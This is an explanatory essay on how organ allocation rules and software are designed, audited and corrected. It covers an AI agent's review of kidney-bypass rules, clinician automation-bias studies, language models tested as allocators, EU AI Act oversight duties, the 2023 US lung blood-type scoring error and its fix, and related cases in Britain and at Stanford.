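People can read the rules, so they can review them before the software handles any kidney. Checking 113 rules is far less work than checking 21,574 recommendations, and no organ deteriorates during the review. A reviewer can also spot a questionable boundary. For one group of kidneys with middling KDPI, the tree recommends staying on the list if creatinine is at most 1.675 and bypassing if it is slightly higher. Some rules include conditions with no obvious medical meaning, such as whether the recorded state is California.

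Pollack and colleagues tried such a review with an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6. The agent chose 18 research papers and two official documents, compared them with the rules, and recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and reversing eight. Adopting all these recommendations would raise the share of kidneys handed to a person from 6.5% to 19%.

All eight reversals would keep kidneys on the list instead of bypassing it. Two concern how much scarring should count. The other six concern high creatinine, which can indicate a sudden injury that the kidney may recover from. The agent cited recent studies suggesting that a kidney with such an injury does not necessarily fail sooner after a transplant. One of the six rules covers donors aged 50 or under with a fairly low KDPI, little scarring and very high creatinine. The interval for the chance that someone accepts their kidneys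 early is only 0.07 to 0.32.

The agent's reasoning has a gap. The studies are evidence that these kidneys would work, but the interval is low because surgeons refuse them. If the kidney stays on the list, surgeons will presumably keep refusing it. Early bypassing might save a good kidney that most hospitals turn down, so reversing the rule could waste it. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal makes sense only if surgeons start to accept such kidneys. Showing surgeons the studies would be a better first step.

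The review was also fairly loose. The researchers encouraged the agent to be permissive about both keeping and reversing rules but did not tell it how to rate evidence, so it developed its own criteria. It sorted most of the rules in groups. No physician checked the results, and Pollack and colleagues present the exercise only as a proof of concept. Auditing rules in advance does not require the agent, though. A panel of kidney doctors and procurement staff could read 113 rules in a few meetings.

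### When clinicians improve on the advice

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person decides well, and seeing the software's advice can change what they decide. Pollack and colleagues did not test their software with clinicians, so the closest evidence comes from other parts of medicine.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In past records, the AI's choices were associated with better results than doctors' choices overall, but not in some kinds of complex case. The experiment used only complex cases, and five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

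Physicians who always followed the AI's single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a somewhat different amount of fluid, and did much better than those who chose something further from it. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

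The format of the advice mattered. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose an optimal treatment only 42.9% of the time. Some who saw several options were frustrated by conflicting suggestions with similar confidence.

Procurement staff may find it harder to improve on poor advice from the software when they can only follow the list or bypass it. The software could suggest a middle option, such as making offers to five more centres before reconsidering.

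### When clinicians follow wrong advice or reject right advice

The physicians in the sepsis study also followed the AI too readily. Those who saw its recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those who had not seen it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the effects of giving clinicians wrong advice and of handing decisions over to them. They asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. An AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the software withheld the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed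 a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction about a condition to mean the patient did not have it. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by two points among those who had. The second group also contained more physicians and older people, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

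A kidney coordinator might similarly misread "a person should decide" as a warning about the kidney. To prevent this, the message could give the reason for the handoff, such as that the records contain only 60 similar kidneys. Staff could also record their own judgement before they see any recommendation, so that researchers could measure how often the software changes their minds and whether those changes improve their decisions.

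Experience does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 cases. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

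Other tasks produce far fewer of these errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the clearest cases of AI leading pathologists into an error made up about 7%. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, though the study had few of them to compare. It did seem to make them worse, which is a concern for kidney offers because they often arrive at night with a few hours to spare.

People also reject good advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' trust in an AI that used tools to check its work with their trust in a version that did not. The rate of trusting a wrong answer was 23.9% with the tool-using AI and 27.4% with the other version, but the rates of distrusting a right answer were 4.6% and 52.9%, respectively. Seeing the checks may have persuaded physicians to accept good answers without helping them much to notice bad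 ones. The distrust rates rest on only five and 37 cases. They also probably overstate outright rejection, because an answer counted as distrusted if a physician ranked it second.

Involving a person does not always improve on the software's decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients than those who did not, but took longer and did not reliably do better than GPT-4 alone. For organ offers, a person may still be necessary even if they don't improve accuracy, because someone has to be accountable to the patients who lose their place.

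### Language models as allocators

Some developers would go further and let a language model help choose the patient. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation has announced work on using such models for organ allocation. Murray, Kim and colleagues tested three models on OPTN records, starting with whether a kidney and a patient were compatible in height, weight and blood type, a check that a few lines of ordinary code would get right every time. The models were right 69% to 78% of the time without the exact criteria and 80% to 88% of the time with them. Given the criteria, Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved no incompatible pairs but missed half of the compatible ones.

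Murray and colleagues also had the models rank 15 compatible patients for each of 20 kidneys, repeating each task 15 times. The order changed between repeats, most of all with GPT-4o, and it also depended on how the researchers set the task. When they left out blood type, height and weight, all three models ranked more Black patients near the top. But when the models had to pick one patient, leaving out the same details made Gemini choose Black patients less often. A published formula gives the same patients the same order every time, and a patient who isn't chosen can check the calculation.

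Dickerson and colleagues compared language models' priorities with those of the Duke survey's respondents. In 14 choices between two kidney patients, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, while the figure for the models ranged from 0.2% to 6%. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they had the option. Asking a model many times therefore does not reproduce the spread of opinion in a population, and a committee that relied on its answers would greatly overestimate how much people agree.

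The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 answers from 132 people. The best model's accuracy in predicting new answers rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same answers. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. Staff could not use such a model's coin flips to decide which cases need a human.

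The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes about compatibility. But better reasoning would not settle whose priorities a model should follow. A committee can also inspect and change a priority weight much more easily than the way a model tends to decide.

### What the law requires

In the US, the allocation rules already limit what such software could do. Procurement staff could not act on a recommendation to bypass the list unless the OPTN's board had approved a test of it, and transplant programmes could still decline the organ.

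The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

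Software for allocating organs could count as high-risk under the AI Act in two ways, both described in Mondaq's *Stakeholder input will influence guidelines for AI Act implementation in healthcare*. It could fall under product safety law, as many medical devices do, or under the list of uses in the Act's Annex III. That list covers the triage of emergency patients, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes, and some decisions about access to essential services. It does not name organ allocation, so whether such software is high-risk would depend on what it does and who uses it.

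A points formula written by a committee probably falls outside the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Software that derives its rules from data, as Pollack and colleagues' does, probably counts as AI. Having a doctor approve each result would not take a hospital's software out of the high-risk category. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement is required to comply with the rules but does not affect whether they apply.

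The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems already on the market may have longer, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

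Making overseers aware of the risk may not be enough. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who worked with the deferring AI first had to confirm that a withheld prediction gave no information about the patient, and they still missed more treatments. A regulator could ask for a trial comparing staff decisions with and without the software, as well as proof of training.

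## Changing the allocation rule once it is in use

A person who oversees allocation software can reject a bad recommendation for one kidney, but if the rule itself is wrong, the next patient is subject to the same mistake. Somebody has to notice the fault, find its cause and persuade a body with the authority to change the rule. Until then, the faulty rule still applies to patients on the waiting list. The best-documented case is the US lung score that took effect in March 2023. Problems appeared within weeks, the OPTN published much of the evidence, and researchers have since measured the correction's effects.

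### Why patients with type O blood lost ground

Lungs from type O donors suit patients of any blood type, but type O patients can take only type O lungs. The mix of blood types among donors closely matches that on the waiting list. Donors in 2019 were 50% type O, 36% type A, 12% type B and 2% type AB, calculated from figures in Swanner's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023). In 2024, 51% of patients on the list were type O and about 36% were type A, according to the lung chapter of the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Valapour, Masotti and colleagues. If every lung went to a patient of the donor's own type, all four groups would have roughly equal chances of a transplant. When a type O lung goes to a type A patient instead, type O patients cannot make up the loss with lungs of another type.

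The rule before 2023 limited these losses by generally offering lungs to patients with the donor's exact blood type before patients who were merely compatible. The new score dropped that preference so that a very sick type A patient could overtake a healthier type O patient. In its place, the score gave points according to x, the share of donors whose blood type rules them out for the patient:

points = 5 × (100^x − 1) / 99

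For type O patients, x is 0.5. Because 100^0.5 is 10, they got 0.455 of the five points rather than about half. No other blood type rules out more donors, so more than nine-tenths of the weight on blood type could never be awarded.

The committee used this steep curve because it wanted one scale for blood type, antibodies and height. Antibodies can rule out nearly every donor, and most of the points on the curve go to patients with so few possible donors.

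Type A patients got 0.046 points, so type O patients led them by 0.41. On the urgency scale, a patient expected to live about 327 days of the next year gets 0.41 points more than one expected to live the whole year. A type A patient who was only that much sicker could therefore match the score of a type O patient for a type O lung. The lead was small even though scores were tightly bunched. Leaving out blood type, the middle half of recipients had between 28.8 and 33.2 points, according to *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024).

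### An error in the simulation

The lung committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because of a 2021 simulation by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, the contractor that analyses US transplant data. The simulation predicted more transplants for type O patients under every version of the score under consideration, so extra weight looked unfair to patients with other blood types.

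The simulation let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so many of the extra type O transplants it predicted could never have happened. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type* explains that the software that ranks real patients correctly screened out incompatible donors. Analysts could have caught the simulation's error with a simple table of its transplants by donor and patient blood type, because any transplant from a type A donor to a type O patient would have revealed it.

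The committee had at least asked for transplants to be counted by blood type once the score was in use. It received the first monitoring report in July 2023. Swanner summarises the results for the three months before and after the change. Transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while those for every other blood type rose. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. Type O patients were no more urgent than others when they joined the list but were more urgent by the time they got a transplant, which suggests that they got sicker while they waited.

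Directors of lung programmes also told the OPTN that a queue of type O patients was building up. By mid-August, 16 patients had approved exceptions for biological disadvantages such as blood type or height. Weiss and Hawkins found that registrations with at least one exception request of any kind rose from 169 in the year before the score was introduced to 307 in the year after, and that monthly requests fell once the OPTN had corrected the points. A jump in exception requests may be a useful early warning that a rule is wrong for a whole group, although some doctors may have made requests only because they had heard about the error.

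### New points in eleven weeks

The committee left the weight on blood type at 5 and changed the scale. It first divided every x by 0.5, the highest value for any blood type, so that type O patients would get the full five points. It then replaced the 100 in the formula with 25, which makes the curve less steep. The last column of the table shows the points after a further change in 2026.

| Patient's blood type | Donors ruled out | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 | Points from May 2026 |
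|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5.00 | 4.72 |
| B | 38% | 0.244 | 2.24 | 2.11 |
| A | 14% | 0.046 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the correction, a type A patient had to be far sicker to get the same priority as a type O patient. If the type O patient was expected to live through the next year, the type A patient had to have only about 172 days left, compared with 327 before the correction.

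The committee also considered keeping the original curve and raising the weight, to as much as 20. Even a weight of 20 would have given type O patients only 1.8 points. Giving them five points would have required a weight of 55, more than the weights for urgency and survival combined.

Committee leaders compared eleven scales. Some gave points only to patients with the donor's exact blood type, which would have brought back the old preference. Others counted how many patients were waiting for each compatible donor. Two more would have based type O patients' points on the urgency points that recipients had at transplant, but members worried that they would have to keep adjusting type O patients' points as the mix of patients changed. A linear scale that still gave type O patients five points would have given type B patients 3.8. Analysts expected the typical lung to travel 467 nautical miles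 under that scale, compared with 409 under the one the committee chose. The actual median under the chosen scale was 424 nautical miles in the first five and a half months.

The change was quick by the standards of allocation policy. The monitoring report is dated 13 July 2023. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) records that public comment ran from 24 August to 7 September, the board approved the change on 22 September, and it took effect on 27 September. That was 76 days after the report, and hospitals had used the old points for 202 days.

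The OPTN saved time mainly by allowing two weeks for public comment instead of the usual 45 days or more. Swanner notes that the board could not skip public comment because the proposal did not meet the OPTN's criteria for emergency action. The OPTN also used an older simulation that analysts could repair immediately, and checked the results by re-ranking real match runs from that spring.

### Transplants and deaths before and after

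Weiss and Hawkins compared three 163-day periods: the last months of the old rule, the months under the original points, and the first months after the correction. Rates are per 100 patient-years, the equivalent of 100 patients waiting for a year or 200 waiting for six months.

| | Old rule | Original points | Corrected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transplant rate** | | | |
| Type O | 256 | 218 | 263 |
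| Type A | 324 | 470 | 437 |
| Type B | 353 | 518 | 479 |
| Type AB | 440 | 897 | 989 |
| **Rate of death or removal as too sick** | | | |
| Type O | 25.7 | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Type A | 20.2 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| Type B | 20.1 | 21.5 | 19.2 |
| Type AB | 18.7 | 29.4 | 49.5 |
| **Type O lungs going to type O patients** | 85.7% | 74.2% | 88.9% |

The high death rates for type AB patients mean very little, because their margins of error imply that each rate is based on only two deaths or removals.

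The correction gave type O patients most of the type O lungs again and returned their transplant rate to its old level. But other patients' transplant rates had risen in the meantime. Type O patients got transplants at 79% of the rate for type A patients under the old rule, 46% under the original points, and only 60% after the correction. This may be partly because a queue had built up, since more type O patients were waiting after the correction than before it.

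Type O patients died or became too sick for a transplant less often under the faulty points than under the old rule, although the margins of error overlap. Under the new score, lungs travelled further to reach the sickest patients of every blood type, which probably protected the type O patients in most danger. Because of the fault, type O patients seem to have benefited much less from the new score than other patients did, but they do not seem to have been more likely to die than before.

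### How many transplants the fault cost

Medical Xpress (2024) reported two estimates of how many transplants type O patients had lost. The OPTN calculated that they had received roughly 35 fewer than expected in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team estimated a loss of 138. At the same pace, the OPTN's figure would have reached about 76 by the time of the correction, so the difference in time period explains only part of the gap.

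*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) gives a third estimate, from researchers at the registry that ran the original simulation. They compared adult patients before and after the correction, adjusting for urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and hospital. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% (margin of error 13% to 47%). Lyden and colleagues also calculated that if the corrected points had applied from the start, with the same number of transplants, type O patients would have received about 58 more lungs (plausible range 35 to 81). Most of those lungs would otherwise have gone to type A patients and the rest to type B patients.

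They estimate that about 105 patients would have died or become too sick for a transplant with or without the correction. With the correction, the number would have been 4.6 lower among type O patients and 4.8 higher among type A and B patients. These estimates are less certain than the transplant figures because the model assumes that blood type affects the risk of death only through the chance of a transplant. They still give a fair picture of the correction, which spread the risk more evenly across blood types and probably saved few lives overall.

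### Weight, scale or simulation

The main problem was the scale that turned a patient's blood type into points, combined with the decision to stop preferring exact matches. The OPTN repaired most of the damage without changing the weight on being hard to match, which the survey of patients, clinicians and the public had helped to set. The faulty simulation did not directly cause type O patients to receive fewer lungs, but its results reassured the committee when members were asking whether those patients needed more help.

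Survey respondents could not have prevented this, because someone who wanted hard-to-match patients to have 18% of the weight would have had no reason to suspect that type O patients would get less than half a point on the scale. A committee can guard against this problem by publishing, next to each weight, the most points that any real patient can earn from it.

A similar fault may remain in the score. The OPTN kept the steep curve for antibodies and height. Under the 2026 points, a patient whose antibodies rule out half of all donors gets 0.43 points, while a type O patient gets 4.72. In the first year of the score, patients whose antibodies ruled out 20% to 79% of donors had 247 transplants per 100 patient-years, compared with 371 for patients with no reported antibodies, though this comparison is rough because hospitals report antibodies unevenly. Valapour and colleagues also suspect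 a gap in the points for height. In 2024, patients between 150 and 160 cm tall had the highest death rate of any height group, and they received transplants more slowly than patients under 150 cm, who get far more points.

Monitoring can also show that a weight is large enough. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* mentions fewer than ten prior living donors on the lung list since the score began, all of whom received a transplant. Their 5% of the weight was evidently enough, though survey respondents would have given them 11%.

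### The emergency change of 2025

Type O patients still had the lowest transplant rate in 2024, at 271 transplants per 100 patient-years, compared with 908 for type AB patients. Valapour and colleagues caution that such a gap is unfair only if equally sick patients have unequal chances. In May 2025, the lung committee heard that about 14.5% of type O lungs were going to patients of other blood types, about the same share as under the old rule (OPTN, 2025).

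By October, the committee had a plan to adjust the priority for blood type again. One member asked which weight would best even out three measures: the percentage of patients who get a transplant, how long they wait and the transplant rate. The presenter replied that analysts would first have to decide how to combine them (OPTN (2025)), so even a change that everyone supports involves choosing what counts as equal.

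The board put that plan aside. HRSA thought the rise in out-of-sequence allocation for lungs might be hiding the effect of the 2023 correction, since new points cannot have their full effect if staff often bypass the ranking. The board therefore asked the committee for a way to make lungs easier to place, which led to the emergency vote in November.

The committee had little time for modelling. It found that deaths on the waiting list would rise if placement efficiency received more than 15% of the weight. At 15%, with a new distance scale, lungs would travel much shorter distances and most of the harm to children and type O patients would disappear, though short patients would remain at risk. All the members were uncomfortable about changing the score at that moment, partly because out-of-sequence allocation for lungs had already fallen nearly to its pre-2023 level. They voted 9 to 0, with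 three abstentions, that the 15% option was the most responsible one if the board insisted on acting. The board approved it by 30 votes to 2, according to its OPTN minutes.

The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* tells supporters that the committee unanimously opposed the change. None of the members wanted to act at all, but the update leaves out the vote. Some board members doubted that bypassing would stay low once the federal government stopped watching so closely.

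The emergency route let the board act before hearing from the public, but the new weights did not take effect until 7 May 2026, 168 days after the vote. The earlier blood type correction included public comment and took less than half as long from the first report to the new points. The OPTN could have held a normal comment period during the 168 days and still introduced the new weights on the same date.

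People commented on the rule after it had taken effect. On 11 June, an anonymous writer on the OPTN comment page strongly objected to the lack of consultation. The Lung Transplant Foundation urged patients and families to write before the 3 July deadline and ask for the original points to be restored. Commenters can still persuade the board to let the change lapse in May 2027, but hospitals will have used it for a year by then.

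The OPTN plans to evaluate the change by treating August 2025 to May 2026, when everyone knew that HRSA was watching, as a separate period (OPTN). Otherwise, its analysts might credit the new weights with a fall in bypassing that happened before the weights changed.

### One child and a federal judge

A court can act much faster than either route. In 2013, Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was dying at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The score that then ranked lung patients by urgency and expected survival did not apply to children under 12. These children had priority for the very few lungs donated by young children, but they could receive adult lungs only after adults and adolescents in the area had turned them down.

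The rule existed because surgeons usually have to trim adult lungs to fit a small child, and because too few young children had received transplants for anyone to predict their survival reliably. Sarah's parents objected that she was being passed over because of her age, although her doctors thought adult lungs could save her. They asked Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, to intervene. She asked the OPTN to review the policy but would not set it aside for one patient.

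On 5 June, Judge Michael Baylson temporarily barred Sebelius from applying the age rule to Sarah, and he soon made the same order for a second child at the hospital. On 10 June, the OPTN's executive committee kept the age rule but let hospitals ask the lung review board to rank a child under 12 as if the child were an adolescent. Sarah received adult lungs on 12 June. They failed almost at once, but a second pair, transplanted a few days later, kept her alive. The OPTN made this exception process permanent in 2014.

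Hospitals cannot have used the route often, because few children need lung transplants. Weiss and Hawkins count 58 patients under 18 on the lung waiting list in the year before the 2023 score, many of them over 12. Only 23 patients under 18 received a transplant that year.

The main objection to the order is that the judge heard from only one family. The person who would have received the lungs had no lawyer and probably never knew about the case. Families with money or access to the press can go to court more easily than others, and if many did, the ranking would depend on who sued first. Judges also have no training in predicting which patient will survive.

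In the judge's defence, Sarah had no other way to get a decision in time, because the OPTN had no procedure for a child under 12 to request an individual review. It created one within days of the order. A rule that excludes a whole group also deserves scrutiny from someone outside the body that wrote it. It would probably have been better to order the OPTN to hear the case within 48 hours and leave the comparison with other patients to people who could see the whole list.

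The 2023 score dealt with the underlying complaint more generally by giving points to everyone under 18. Children's share of first offers rose from 4.1% to 11.0%. Their transplant rate rose from 111 to 143 per 100 patient-years, although with so few children the increase could be due to chance.

### Britain's liver score

People have argued for years over the UK's rule for allocating livers, even though it does what its designers intended. Since 2018, the UK has ranked most adults who need a liver by the Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available, software predicts how much of the next five years each patient would live with that liver and without it. The patient's score is the difference between the two predictions.

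Younger patients tend to score low because of the five-year limit. These invented figures show how it works:

| | Predicted years with a transplant | Predicted years without | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Patient aged 60 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The 30-year-old might live for another 40 years with a new liver, but the score counts only the first five. Since most patients do well for five years after a transplant, predicted survival with a transplant varies little, and the ranking depends mostly on who is likely to die soon without one. The model predicts that older patients will die sooner, so age can count for a lot even when a young patient is very ill.

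In *The Lancet* in 2023, Attia and colleagues pointed out another problem with the model. With everything else equal, it could predict that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than patients who did not have cancer, probably because past cancer patients joined the list with livers that still worked fairly well. The prediction may have fitted the old records, but it made no sense to rank patients with cancer lower because of it.

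That same year, the *Financial Times* reported on a woman in her early thirties with cystic fibrosis whose family was campaigning against the score. They had found it very hard to learn how the score worked or who could change it. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defended the score by saying that fewer patients were dying on the waiting list. This is a serious defence, because preventing those deaths was a large part of the score's purpose, but it does not address the family's objection, which was about whether five years is the right period to count.

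A longer prediction period would favour younger patients, but predictions over 20 years would be much less reliable. Monitoring reports cannot show which period to choose, and it would be reasonable to ask patients and the public. NHS Blood and Transplant's 2025 selection policy still used the score to rank patients.

### Race in the kidney formulas

US kidney allocation has removed race from two formulas. One uses a blood test to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time when the estimate falls to 20 or below. A widely used version of the formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A test result that gave a white patient an estimate of 18 therefore gave an otherwise identical Black patient 20.9, so the Black patient's waiting time did not start.

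The OPTN banned such formulas in 2022. In January 2023, it gave hospitals a year to find the Black patients whom the formulas had delayed and restore their lost waiting time. By March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of about two years, the Associated Press reported. These figures don't measure additional transplants, and each patient who moves up the list pushes others down. But the OPTN at least tried to compensate these patients for past errors, whereas type O lung patients got better points from September 2023 and nothing for the months before. Restoring waiting time is a natural remedy on the kidney list, which ranks patients largely by how long they have waited, but the lung score has no points for waiting.

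The other formula is the KDPI, which grades donors' kidneys. Being Black or having hepatitis C could each raise a donor's score by up to 20 percentage points. Dale and colleagues describe a test on nearly 67,000 transplants in which dropping race barely changed how well the formula predicted which kidneys would fail. Its accuracy went from 0.640 to 0.639, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The OPTN removed both factors on 31 October 2024.

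*Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* (Booker, 2025) compared the six months before the change with the six months after. The median KDPI of Black donors fell from 69% to 58%, and the share of their kidneys that went unused fell from 31.5% to 29.0%. For donors with hepatitis C, the median KDPI fell by the same amount, but the unused share rose from 28.5% to 31.0%. Each period included just over 2,000 kidneys from Black donors and fewer from donors with hepatitis C, so either change in the unused share could be due to chance. Surgeons can also see a donor's hepatitis C result, so a lower KDPI may not make them more willing to accept the kidney.

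In Booker's figures, the share of kidneys left unused fell in three of the four KDPI ranges after the formula changed and stayed the same in the fourth, but the overall share barely moved, from 28.9% to 28.7%. More donors fell into the worst range after the change, and hospitals leave about two-thirds of those kidneys unused. A committee that monitored the change by looking only at the separate ranges would think hospitals had become clearly more willing to use kidneys, when part of the difference came from relabelling them.

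### Stanford's vaccine ranking

In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals used a formula to rank employees for the first 5,000 or so doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, and had to correct the ranking within days. The formula gave points for age, for the risk of an employee's job and department, and for criteria from the state's health guidance. Only seven of more than 1,300 residents and fellows, the junior doctors treating many of the Covid patients, made the first list.

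Residents are young, and because they rotate between departments, many had no fixed workplace that the formula could score. Neither their age nor their rotation reflects how much contact they had with infected patients. Apparently, the hospital's leaders either had not checked how many residents were on the list before announcing it or had not acted on what they found.

Hundreds of doctors protested on 18 December, and Stanford's leaders apologised and promised to vaccinate residents sooner. They could act quickly because the hospital controlled the rule and needed no outside approval. It also helped that the doctors left out worked in the same building, knew one another and could count how many of them were on the list. A type O patient waiting at home for a lung, by contrast, cannot know how many others have been passed over.
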